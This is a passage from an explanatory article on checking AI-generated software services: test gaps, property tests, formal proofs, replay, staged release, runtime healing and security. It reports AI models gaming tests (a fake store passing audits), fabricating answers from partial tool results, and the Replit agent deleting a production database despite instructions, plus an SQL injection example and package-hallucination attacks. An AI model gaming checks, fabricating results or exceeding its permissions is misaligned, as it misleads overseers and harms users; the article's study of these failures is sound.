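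The demand for speed put Jitskit's model under strong pressure to exploit such gaps. SelfEvolve is under less pressure because it only has to pass its tests, in at most six attempts. But its specification is a single sentence instead of three cards, and nobody adds to it between attempts.

### Faults that even the auditor missed

The auditor ran every 15 rounds on the Meta traffic and accounted for only 1 percent of that run's $79 cost. Liu and colleagues credit it with catching three shortcuts in the run. In two of the three, however, the ordinary correctness tests detected the wrong data first, and the auditor's contribution was to restrict what later versions could do.

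One of these faults shows how rare an error can be. A store sometimes returned a *torn read*, a mixture of an old value and a new one, when a read overlapped with a write to the same value. The store was supposed to detect this from a marker that was meant to change with every write, but the marker stayed the same if the new value had the same length as the old one. Ten audits of the code missed the fault. Tests that checked the complete value of every reply found it three times in 675 million reads.

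If a fault appears with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 225 million, a thousand tests would find the fault with a probability of about 0.0004 percent, and even 675 million would miss it one time in 20. A dozen tests of a generated service have practically no chance of revealing such an error. The error will still occur in a busy service, though it may never occur in a lightly used one.

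Another fake store also passed code audits. It kept one bit per key to record that the key existed, made up the value on each read, and ran 37 times faster. Checking the full value of every key stopped it.

After this testing, Liu and colleagues examined the finished stores and found that they were still not ready for production. The speed test lasted only 30 seconds, so none of the stores could reclaim unneeded disk space. Several reach a fixed limit after the end of the test and shut down. One silently overwrites old keys. Another drops a write if it finds no free place after 64 tries, an event labelled "extremely rare" in a code comment. Stores built for values of one length cut longer values short.

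Longer and more varied tests would close some of these gaps, and a fuller specification would close others. The dropped writes are harder to address, because the store scores better on the test when it skips a slow step, and the test almost never reaches the case where that step matters. Liu and colleagues think such faults probably call for formal verification.

### Tests that the generator cannot anticipate

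*Independent tests* come from a source other than the model that wrote the code, and are not derived from that code. They can be demanding. The tests added in BackendForge cut GPT-5.5's success rate almost in half. A running system has few sources of independent tests. It can use recordings of an offline service, or tests that people wrote in advance for a whole class of services, such as anything that reads a sensor. It can also have a second model write tests, but these are less independent because both models read the same request.

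Some tests do not need a known answer at all. A *property-based test* states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program then tries many random inputs. For the crowd monitor, three such rules might be:

- The density is never negative.
- Doubling the number of people in every reading doubles the density.
- Adding a reading older than all the others doesn't change the result.

The version that picks the oldest reading satisfies the first two rules but breaks the third, so the test exposes it even if nobody knows that the right answer is 2.4. A monitor that returns a percentage of capacity satisfies all three, so testing these rules would not reveal the misunderstanding about units.

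Models can also write the properties that code is tested against. Anthropic built an agent that reads a function, its documentation and its existing tests, and derives properties to check. Among more than 100 popular Python packages, the agent found a real bug in a function of the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers, but the repair it proposed was wrong. Engineers traced the cause to a numerically unstable calculation and fixed that instead. In a system without engineers, the test would still have revealed the bug, but the model's repair would have introduced a new one.

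The rules for how software should behave are hard to derive because programmers seldom write them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies *logic bugs*, in which software breaks one of these implicit rules. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes and error messages that automated tools look for. Anthropic compared four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This is encouraging for systems with only a minute or two for checking, because they may not need an elaborate procedure.

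Random test inputs work only if the model writing the code has no access to them. Jitskit's coder had no access to the seed that rearranged the keys, but in SelfEvolve, the model that writes the function receives the tests along with the requirement. A similar system could generate new inputs after the code is finished and check the function's properties on them, which takes little time for a function that runs in milliseconds.

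### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *formal verification*, people state a property of a program in a mathematical language and produce a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof.

This division of labour suits language models. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model that writes its own tests can lower the standard by writing weak ones, but it can't do this with a proof as long as somebody else has fixed the property to be proved.

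Until recently, formal verification took too much work for nearly all software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler, and about 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem.

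Anthropic took the properties from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on large numbers of random inputs to find crashes, and turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the compiled program ends normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, so no person will read them and people have to rely on the proof checker. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed.

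These proofs are narrow, and a similar proof for the crowd monitor would be too. One version of the monitor picks the newest reading and the other picks the oldest, but both crash if a square has no readings, because Python cannot take the maximum or minimum of an empty list. An attempt to prove that they never crash would fail and reveal the fault. After a repair, the proof would succeed for both versions, even though one of them would still return 0.3 for a packed square.

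To tell the two apart, somebody has to state what the answer should be. For a request at time t, one could require that

monitor(t) = people(r) / area(r),

where r is a reading taken no later than t, and no other reading taken by t is more recent than r. The version that picks the oldest reading cannot satisfy this statement, and no proof of it would get past the checker. But the statement leaves open what happens when there are no readings, how old the latest one may be, and how quickly the reply must arrive. It also fixes the unit as people per unit of area. A model that had misread "density" would have written a different formula and then proved, correctly, that its code matches it.

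The head of Anthropic's Claude Code recently had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into a formal language, and a few short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two specialists at the verification company Runtime Verification, describes this as an excellent way to find bugs but not as evidence that the code is correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove.

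A good specification can detect errors that a project's tests miss. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs from SWE-Bench, a collection of real programming problems, in which developers accepted faulty code and fixed it later. For these bugs, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty version from the fixed one, which the project's own tests fail to do. The paper also describes tasks where the code passes its tests but no prover can determine within its budget whether the code meets its specification. A system that requires a proof needs a rule for handling these cases.

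Every proof also depends on a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. They don't cover faults that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other libraries while running, or when the hardware misbehaves. This gap matters for generated services, which usually handle many requests at once and constantly load libraries, but it may narrow. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't require trusting the compiler.

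When a precise standard exists, a proof can show that software follows it, as well as that it doesn't crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, follows the format's published specification. OpenNET describes another experiment, in which a model wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. Anthropic then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and standard Python. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known special cases. The proof covered only the formal description, so Anthropic had to run both interpreters to find these differences.

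## Whether a generated service fits the system around it

A generated service integrates *seamlessly* if its callers can rely on the whole service contract without having to change. This involves five conditions, and a service can meet some of them and break others. For example, a crowd monitor can come with a proof that it returns the newest reading in people per square metre, but it is still useless to the Hyderabad guide if the reply arrives after the guide has stopped waiting.

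### Five conditions

At 5 p.m. the guide asks for the density at the Charminar, and a generated monitor sends this reply:

```
{ "location": "Charminar",
  "density": 0.0,
  "unit": "people per square metre",
  "measured_at": "2026-12-05T11:28:00+05:30" }
```

All four fields are present, each has the right type, and the time is a valid time, so a check of the form passes. The square is in fact packed. Its sensor sent an empty message at 4:58 p.m., and the monitor handled it badly in every other respect:

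| Condition | What callers may rely on | What this monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Four fields of fixed types | Met the condition |
| Meaning | Times in the correct time zone | Copied 11:28 from a sensor that uses universal time and labelled it as Indian time, so a two-minute-old message looks more than five hours old |
| State and side effects | A request changes no stored data | Saved the zero as a new reading, which distorts later averages |
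| Timing | A reply within five seconds | Took eight seconds |
| Behaviour on failure | An error if the sensor has no reading | Returned a density of zero |

The guide stopped listening after five seconds and never used the reply, but the false zero is still in the database.

Side effects are most dangerous when a caller repeats a request. Suppose a shop asks a payment service to charge $40 and the reply gets lost. The shop cannot tell whether the charge went through, so it tries again. A well-designed payment service has the caller attach an identifier to each payment, stores it with the result, and returns that result if the request is repeated. A generated version that ignores the identifier charges the customer twice, and both replies look normal. A slow service makes this more likely, since every timeout can lead to a retry.

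Callers also cope much better with an error than with a plausible wrong value. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing language models that call services, puts late replies, error codes and renamed fields in one category, and outdated values or empty results without an error in another. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference by inserting one fault per run while six models worked on 24 tasks. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs, but a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, in only 58.8 percent. The second figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs where nothing was wrong. Instructing the models to check every result did not help.

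Incomplete data can be worse than none. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), models given partial results invented an answer in up to 38 percent of cases, but they tended to report failure when given a flat refusal. A monitor without a reading should therefore return an error rather than a zero, especially if its caller is an ordinary program, which would treat the zero as a real reading.

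### Three services replaced without telling the users

Adnan and colleagues tested integration in a user study with 15 students, who each used the guide for 10 to 15 minutes. In each session, three of the guide's nine services were secretly replaced with generated ones. On average, the students rated the application 4.0 out of 5, the accuracy of its services 4.1 and their relevance 4.2.

These ratings are good, but they are weak evidence about the generated services. The paper gives no separate ratings for sessions that used one, and the study had no comparison group that used only the original services. Many students may never have encountered a generated service. If the researchers chose the three services to replace at random, a request that needs two services has a 42 percent chance (6/9 × 5/8) of using no generated ones.

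| Services needed | Chance that at least one is generated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 76% |

Two thirds of the 15 sessions combined several services. If those ten sessions needed two services each and the other five needed one, only about half of the sessions would have involved a generated service. The overall average of 4.1 could then come from an average of 4.6 in sessions without a generated service and 3.6 in sessions with one.

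Students may also have given high ratings to wrong data. People do notice some errors. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated genuine AI answers as more accurate than made-up ones, and a student who knows Laad Bazaar might likewise spot an invented restaurant. But students could not judge a crowd density of 0.3 from the number alone, and there was no real crowd to compare it with because the guide's sensors were simulated.

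In their feedback, students most often asked for crowd monitoring, which was already one of the nine services. This suggests that something did go wrong. Either the dialogue did not offer the service or the service did not work, and the paper does not report which.

The experiment does show that the substitutions did not ruin pages often enough to make the ratings fall sharply. This is mostly evidence about the form of the replies, and the guide can handle some variation in form because it uses plain text for any data type it doesn't recognise. Adnan and colleagues had a working original for each of the nine services, so they could have tested the fit directly by sending the same requests to both versions and comparing the replies.

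### Contract tests depend on their inputs

The check of this kind that takes the least effort is a *contract test*, which sends prepared requests to a service and compares the replies with what callers rely on. The people who maintain each caller often write these expectations, and the test misses any requirement that nobody has written down. The guide's developers might require a density and a unit in each reply, or an error if the square has no sensor.

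Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many wrong programs get through checks like these in *Accepted but Wrong*. They collected small programs affected by an update to Python, Node.js or the database SQLite. Some of the updates cause an error, but others silently change a result, for example by making a program print a priority as 3 instead of Priority.HIGH. For each program, they assembled a set of possible repairs, ran them all, and counted the wrong ones that a given check would have accepted.

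| Check before release | Wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Program runs and its output has the right form (earlier study) | 80% |
| Output matches the old program on a typical input (earlier study) | 36% |
| Output meets all requirements on typical inputs | 41% |
| The same, with one edge input added | 6.5% |
| The same as the third row, with up to three inputs by GPT-5.6-luna added | 7.0% |

An *edge input* is one that triggers the documented change. For the crowd monitor, a square whose sensor has sent an empty message would be an edge input, while a busy square with a working sensor would be typical. The last three rows use the same requirements, so the whole improvement comes from the choice of inputs. The improvement also didn't lead to more correct repairs being blocked, since each of these three checks blocked about 1 percent of them.

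Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the release notes and the requirements but not the program, and it wrote test inputs nearly as good as their own. They got the right answers by running the old program, so the model did not have to supply them. They also tried letting the model exclude inputs when it judged that the old answer no longer applied. The share of wrong repairs released then rose to 15.7 percent, because the model had discarded many of the inputs that would have exposed them.

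The exact percentages depend on which wrong repairs are among the options. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had models write the whole program and looked at the wrong programs that ran without errors. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, one edge input reduced the share of these programs that were released from 52 to 11 percent. For GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71 to 48 percent. Only 23 of that model's 199 programs that ran were wrong, so the estimate is rough, but its mistakes seem to have been harder to catch.

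This method needs an old program that still runs and a note of what has changed. An operator replacing a service that is offline may have, at most, recordings of its replies, and a new service has no earlier version to compare it with.

A contract test can also pass because the test environment is too lenient. Chen and colleagues describe three tasks in which the repaired program reused an old login token when it should have logged in again before making a request. The stand-in for the real service accepted the old token, so the request appeared to succeed.

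Tests of behaviour on failure also have gaps. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, Tigulla and Vieira (2026) asked three open models to write tests that send missing, empty or malformed values to two demonstration shop applications. The best single run triggered 5 of 9 known failures in one shop and 8 of 14 in the other. The known failures include only those that at least one run had found, so the true coverage is probably lower. When told to replace a value with "null", the models sent an empty field and never left the field out, although the two can cause different errors. They got this right only after seeing examples.

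Detailed instructions also had the drawback of directing attention to individual fields, so only the plainest prompt led a model to try checking out with an empty cart. The tests also recorded a failure only if the server returned an error code of 500 or higher, so a monitor that returned zero for every broken sensor would pass them all.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains requests that a test writer would not think of. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses recorded traffic to test changes to its recommendation system. The current and changed versions run side by side, and the platform sends both the same recorded requests and compares the results.

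A replay does not reproduce the original timing, so it can miss faults that depend on timing. One change at Meta left a task running after its request had timed out, and the task could then crash the program, but only if the timeout came at a particular moment. The change passed its checks before release, and the fault appeared later, when a replay for another experiment happened to cause many such timeouts.

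Stored data can differ too. Nadgowda and colleagues explain that some of Meta's data stores change continuously, so the same request gives a different result on an outdated copy, for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. The crowd monitor has a simple version of this problem, because yesterday's request for the density "now" makes sense only with yesterday's readings.

Replay can also damage live systems, because the service under test calls other services. A changed ranking program at Meta sent wrongly shaped data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines could not serve anyone until they restarted. Meta now directs replayed calls to separate copies of other services where it can. Programs in the copies of one ranking service crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the programs that serve users. When a service is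 too expensive to copy, a monitor watches the shared service and stops the experiment if errors persist. This happened to about 5 percent of the experiments on that ranking service over three months.

Few operators of generated services have these safeguards. An operator who replays a week of recorded payments against the real payment provider will charge every customer again.

### Shadow running

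In shadow running, the system sends the new service a copy of each request as it arrives, so the test uses current data. The system logs the new service's replies and compares them with the original service's, but callers receive only the original's replies. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that such gradual methods are used because tests before release cannot fully predict how a system behaves in use.

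Shadow running leaves side effects largely untested, because the new service's actions must not take effect. A payment service in shadow mode cannot charge anyone, so the step that might charge twice never runs. Sequences of requests are hard to test for the same reason. If the shadow service does not save a reservation, it will reject the confirmation that follows, and the comparison will show a difference unrelated to the service's quality. Shadow running also cannot show how a caller would have reacted to the new replies.

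The larger obstacle for generated services is that shadow running needs a working original. An operator who expects an outage could have the replacement written in advance and shadow-run it alongside the original until the outage, but a replacement written after a sudden failure can't be tested this way.

Human judgment can sometimes replace the original as the standard. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a company's new method for choosing between outside providers. At first the method only recorded which provider it would have chosen. In two incidents, it would have switched to a second provider while the existing rules kept using a failing one. Operators reviewed the records before they enabled the method for one type of request in one region, with traffic limits and a switch to turn it off. The paper presents only three such records and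 does not treat them as a full experiment. The review also took operators' time, and there is no time for such a review while a caller waits.

### Releasing to a few users, and the rule of three

In a *staged release*, the new service at first answers only a small share of real callers. For changes to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5 to 10 percent of traffic and watching delays, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. These measures would quickly reveal a monitor that crashes or takes eight seconds to reply, but probably not one that promptly returns a wrong value, such as 0.3 for a packed square.

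As with the rare faults in Jitskit's stores, operators need a lot of traffic to rule out rare failures, even if they recognise every one. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations at 95 percent confidence. This rate is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. The last column of the table assumes that the service receives 10,000 requests a day and sends 5 percent of them, or 500, to the new version.

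| Requests without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | half an hour |
| 300 | 1% | 14 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60 days |

A two-day trial at this rate covers 1,000 requests and can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. A payment service that then handled all 10,000 requests a day could still make up to 30 wrong charges daily, compared with one at a failure rate of 0.01 percent.

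The rule also applies only if later requests resemble the ones in the trial. Three hundred correct replies on a day when every sensor works don't show how the service will handle a broken sensor.

A service written for one tourist may receive only ten requests before the tourist goes home. Even if all ten replies are correct, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Fahim and Ferrari's precaution of giving new code only to the person who asked for it limits the damage a fault can do, but it also limits the evidence about whether the code works. An operator can instead examine many services from the same generator. If 300 of them, chosen at random, are free of faults, then at most about 1 percent of the generator's services are faulty, with the same confidence. This limits the likely risk of a fault in the next service but doesn't show that the service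 is sound, and someone has to examine all 300.

### What rollback can undo

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version of a service when the new one doesn't work properly. It is quick if a previous version exists and still works. If the generated service is entirely new, or replaced one that is still offline, rolling back leaves callers with no working service.

Rolling back also leaves the original problem in place. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* reports that when a program stops working after an update to a component it uses, reverting the update makes the program build again but does not resolve the incompatibility. Rollback does not reverse what the service has already done, either. The operator has to refund the double charges separately, and the false zeros stay among the crowd readings until somebody finds and deletes them. A generated service that writes data should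 therefore mark each record it creates, so that people can identify it later.

### Format adapters written at run time

Sometimes two services both work and differ only in their data formats, so a model only needs to write an adapter between them. An adapter normally stores nothing and has no side effects, so the hardest condition to meet is preserving the meaning of the data.

Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, tested this on the boundaries of 222 real farm fields. The data were in a format based on one from the machinery maker John Deere, and a dozen open models had to convert them to GeoJSON, a common format for maps. The models either converted each record directly or wrote a Python program to do it. They had one example of the target format and no human help. The table shows the average share of exactly correct results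 for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the best model overall.

| Data to convert | Direct conversion | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Boundary and identifier | 99.5% | 91.3% |
| The same, with area in hectares | 100% | 93.1% |
| The same, with area converted to acres | 0% | 75.2% |

Direct conversion was better than generated code when the model only had to move values to new places. When multiplication was required, neither this model nor any other produced an exactly correct record by direct conversion. Some of these failures may be small, since the comparison rejected even rounding differences. Generated code avoids this problem because the computer does the multiplication.

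The reference answers may also contain errors. Falcão and colleagues had to regenerate the acre data because repeated conversions had made the numbers imprecise. The example printed in the paper gives the expected area of a 0.0922-hectare field as 0.248 acres, but the correct figure is 0.228. The rest of the data is very unlikely to be that far off, because three quarters of the programs matched it.

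The 75 percent would also have different consequences in practice. In the experiment, the model wrote a new program for each record. A running system would write one adapter and reuse it, so a wrong conversion factor would make the area of every field wrong. Testing the adapter on a field of 1 hectare, which is 2.471 acres, would expose the error before the system reused the adapter.

Larsen and Moghaddam got somewhat different results with commercial models on their ten conversions. On average, generated adapters were fully correct 83 percent of the time and direct conversion 77 percent. The best model, Grok 4.1 Fast with extended reasoning, reached 90 percent with generated adapters and was also the cheapest of the six. But it and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a simple conversion of sensor data from Celsius to Fahrenheit, though both solved a harder task that combined all the types of mismatch.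 It is hard to say why with only three runs per setting.

Timing is a problem only while the model generates the adapter, which took between 10 and 104 seconds on average, depending on the model. After that, each conversion took less than a millisecond.

Larsen and Moghaddam's system also checks each result against the formal description of the target format. If the check fails, the system prompts the model for three new mappings between the fields and takes a majority vote. If that fails too, a fixed program matches fields by the similarity of their names and applies known unit conversions. These safeguards changed the accuracy only slightly and in one case reduced it. A temperature of 44 degrees that should be 65 is still a number, so it passes the check and the later steps never run.

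The last of these steps always produces a result, because Larsen and Moghaddam consider a failed conversion worse than an approximate one. That may be true for a weather display, but if the field holds a payment amount, returning an error is safer because the caller can stop before anyone pays the wrong sum.

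## What can go wrong when nobody reviews the code

Most companies have a second programmer read new payment code before it goes live. A system that writes a service while the caller waits skips this step, and automated checks replace only part of that review.

### What a reviewer contributes

Suppose a model has written a service that charges customers' cards. A reviewer might question the requirement itself, asking whether the shop should charge anyone before checking its stock, or notice a missing safeguard, such as a limit on how many cards one visitor can try per minute. The reviewer also approves the code under their own name, so the company knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

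Automated checks do the routine part of this work well, such as establishing that the code compiles, passes its tests and avoids forbidden operations. But they compare the code with something that somebody has already written down, so they can't detect when the requirement itself is wrong. This is how GPT-6.1 came to build Mailspring's useless button for checking mail. The problem predates language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a person who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules.

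In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write the 28 web back ends specified in *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether such programs work and then attacks them. One prompt gave no security instructions, another named the weaknesses that the benchmark attacks, and a third contained requirements from a security manual Farinha had written. Farinha then searched the code for safeguards that the benchmark doesn't test for.

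| Safeguard | Files with no instructions | Files with tested weaknesses named | Files with requirements from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests or resources | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Limits on the length of fields | 0 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Lock after failed logins | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

A text search can show that a safeguard is present but not whether it works, and some of the back ends have no login to protect. Still, the model was able to write these safeguards but left them out until somebody asked for them, and the tests would not have revealed that they were missing.

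The 144 microservices in the study by Adnan and colleagues may have a similar weakness. Code from Claude Code and Codex was 20 to 30 percent less complex than the human-written originals, on measures that count the branches in a program and estimate how hard it is to follow. The lower complexity could mean tidier code, or it could reflect missing error handling and input checks, as in research that Adnan and colleagues cite. Their measures cannot distinguish between the two.

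### Healer: continuing after an error

A wrong result that raises no error is the hardest failure to detect, and the best measurements of it come from a system designed to suppress errors. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*, built Healer, which has a model write repair code at the moment a Python program would otherwise crash. It works on the program's live state, meaning the current values of its variables:

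1. A line of the program raises an error that no existing code handles.
2. Healer collects the source code, the error message, the location of the error and the program's state.
3. A model receives all of this and writes a short piece of repair code.
4. Healer runs the repair code on the state as it was before the error.
5. If the repair code runs, Healer copies the new state back and the program continues with the next line. If the repair code fails too, the program stops and reports the error.

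In the paper's example, a tool that collects system logs crashes because the folder it wants to create already exists. Healer's repair code adds "_tmp" to the folder's name, and the tool finishes its work. This saves the logs, but another program that looks for them under the usual name will not find them. Healer leaves the faulty line in place, so the error can happen again.

The developers tested Healer on 1,185 combinations of a faulty program and an input that made the program crash. With GPT-4, the program continued in 72.8 percent of cases but produced the right result in only 39.6 percent. In about a third of all cases, then, the program gave a wrong answer instead of visibly crashing. Ignoring the error and continuing would have produced the right result in only 4.3 percent of cases.

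These figures are old, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the gap between how often the program continued and how often it was right is still instructive. This is especially so for a set of 47 newer problems that the model was unlikely to have seen in training, where the program continued in 76.6 percent of cases and was right in 17 percent. The paper calls this performance comparable, but that is true only of how often the program continued.

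Whether it is safer to continue than to stop depends on what each outcome costs. Let c be the share of errors after which the program continues and r the share after which it also gives the right result. Let S be the cost of a stop and W the cost of a wrong result. Always stopping costs S per error. Healer costs (1 − c)S + (c − r)W, if a correct repair costs nothing. Continuing is therefore cheaper when

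W / S < c / (c − r).

For GPT-4 on the main set, the right-hand side is 0.728 / 0.332, or about 2.2. On the newer problems it is about 1.3. Stopping is therefore the better choice if a wrong result is more than about twice as bad as a crash. The log collector is probably within this limit, because a folder with an odd name is better than no logs. A payment service is not, because a customer can repeat a failed payment but may not notice a wrong one for weeks. A better model raises the limit, but the operator still has to know c and r for their own program.

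Healer's developers suggest confining it to a "comfort zone" of parts where mistakes do little harm, such as the user interface, and drawing up a list of permitted kinds of repair. To see what such a list would contain, they examined 204 repairs that had kept a program running but led to a wrong result. (Their table of results implies 161 such repairs, so the shares are approximate.) About 75 percent followed patterns that a simple program could recognise, such as assigning a new value or importing a library. The developers conclude that the risks are manageable. But every repair they examined was wrong, so a list that permits all these patterns would let about three quarters of them through. It would block rarer and cruder ones, such as skipping the rest of a block of code (2.4 percent).

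Stopping when a check fails does not catch wrong programs that pass every check. In the study by Trooskens and colleagues, a rule to stop on errors would have let through every wrong program.

### Working code that an attacker can exploit

A service can give every ordinary caller the right answer and still be insecure. Here are two ways in which a generated restaurant finder might look up a cuisine in the guide's database:

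```python
# open to attack
db.execute("SELECT name, address FROM restaurants "
           "WHERE cuisine = '" + cuisine + "'")

# safe
db.execute("SELECT name, address FROM restaurants "
           "WHERE cuisine = ?", (cuisine,))
```

Both versions of the guide's code find the same restaurants for a tourist who asks for Mughlai food, so both would pass a test written from that request. The first version pastes the tourist's text into a database command. An attacker can enter text that ends the intended command early and adds a request for customers' email addresses, which the guide will display as restaurants. The second version passes the text separately, so the database never treats it as a command.

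BaxBench measures how common such flaws are. It starts each generated back end in an isolated environment, runs functional tests, and then tries real attacks, such as reading files outside the permitted folder. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reran the benchmark and added 40 tasks, with specifications, tests and attacks written by GPT-5. Farinha (2026) repeated the original tasks in two Python frameworks, with Claude Opus 4.7 working as an agent in Claude Code.

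| Model | Tasks | Works | Works and resists the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BaxBench | 81% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 new tasks | 83% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, FastAPI | BaxBench | 82% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Flask | BaxBench | 86% | 64% |

On the new tasks, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working back ends had an exploitable flaw. The rows for Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7 show that flaws remained common in late 2026 when nobody asked for security. They don't establish that security stayed the same between the two models, because each Opus row is based on 28 back ends and Sonnet's rows cover 14 frameworks.

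Even a back end that resists all the attacks may be insecure. Von Arx and colleagues wrote a second set of attacks for the original BaxBench tasks in the same automated way, and it flagged more than twice as many programs as the set written by experts. A manual audit of all 71 new attacks found only one that was unsound. But the new set missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' set had caught, mostly because it did not test for passwords stored as plain text.

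The easiest defence is to ask the model for secure code. In the published BaxBench results, 56 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's programs both worked and resisted attack, and this rose to 69 percent when the prompt named the weaknesses being tested. An operator cannot know in advance what attackers will try, so Farinha's test, which took its requirements from a general manual, is more realistic. Adding those requirements raised the share of working programs that resisted the attacks from 65 to 86 percent, but the number that worked fell from 26 to 21 of 28. As a result, the number that did both rose only from 17 to 18. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also found that guidance on the likely risks made back ends safer but slightly less likely to work.

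Some of Farinha's programs failed because they set stricter rules than their callers followed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. Farinha argues that the tests are at fault, but has an interest in the result, having written both the manual and the tool that delivers it. An operator replacing an offline service still has to serve existing customers with five-character passwords, so a service that locks them out does not work as a replacement, even if it is safer.

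Another common defence is to scan the code with a static analyser, which quickly searches for known insecure patterns without running the code. According to von Arx and colleagues, these tools miss real flaws and raise false alarms, and their quality varies with the programming language. A language model can read the code instead, but it may approve code that doesn't run. In two of the 59 short tasks in Farinha's other experiment, the code didn't run, yet GPT-4o, serving as the judge, passed it on every security test.

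### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that a computer downloads from a public collection. A model sometimes writes code that imports a plausible-sounding package that nobody has published. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and at least 21.7 percent for open models. These rates are probably lower for newer models.

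If a model's code requires a package that doesn't exist, the service fails to start. But an attacker can publish a package under the invented name, and the next time a model invents it, the system downloads and runs the attacker's code. The attack works only if models invent the same name again. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a sample of their prompts ten times each, 43 percent of the invented names came up every time.

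A human programmer might look up an unfamiliar package before installing it. An automated system can use a list of allowed packages, as Kasnesis and colleagues do, and block downloads of anything else. If the model invents a package name, the download fails, and the system can detect the error and return it to the model. One of Farinha's back ends failed in a similarly harmless way because it needed a hashing library that was not installed. However, somebody has to extend the list when a new service needs another package, and an allowed package can still contain a flaw or come under an attacker's control.

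### More access than the task needs

The restaurant finder only has to read one table. If it connects to the database with the guide's own account, it can also read the customers' email addresses and delete the crowd readings. The harm a flaw can do depends on this access as much as on the code. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. If the finder's account could read only the restaurant table, an attacker using the unsafe lookup would find no email addresses.

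A sandbox applies the same idea to the rest of the computer, for instance by blocking access to files and to the internet. It can't check whether a permitted action is correct. A payment service must be able to charge cards, and a sandbox that allows one charge of $40 will usually allow a second. Healer can also run its repair code in a sandbox, which protects the files on the machine, but the new values still go back into the program, where a wrong value can do damage.

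In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live data, although the customer had told it to change nothing. This is the best-known incident involving too much access, and Adnan and colleagues cite it to illustrate what can happen when autonomous systems work on critical data. Code review would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent made it directly, using access it already had, and not through a newly generated service. Replit responded by separating the databases that its agents use for development from those in production.

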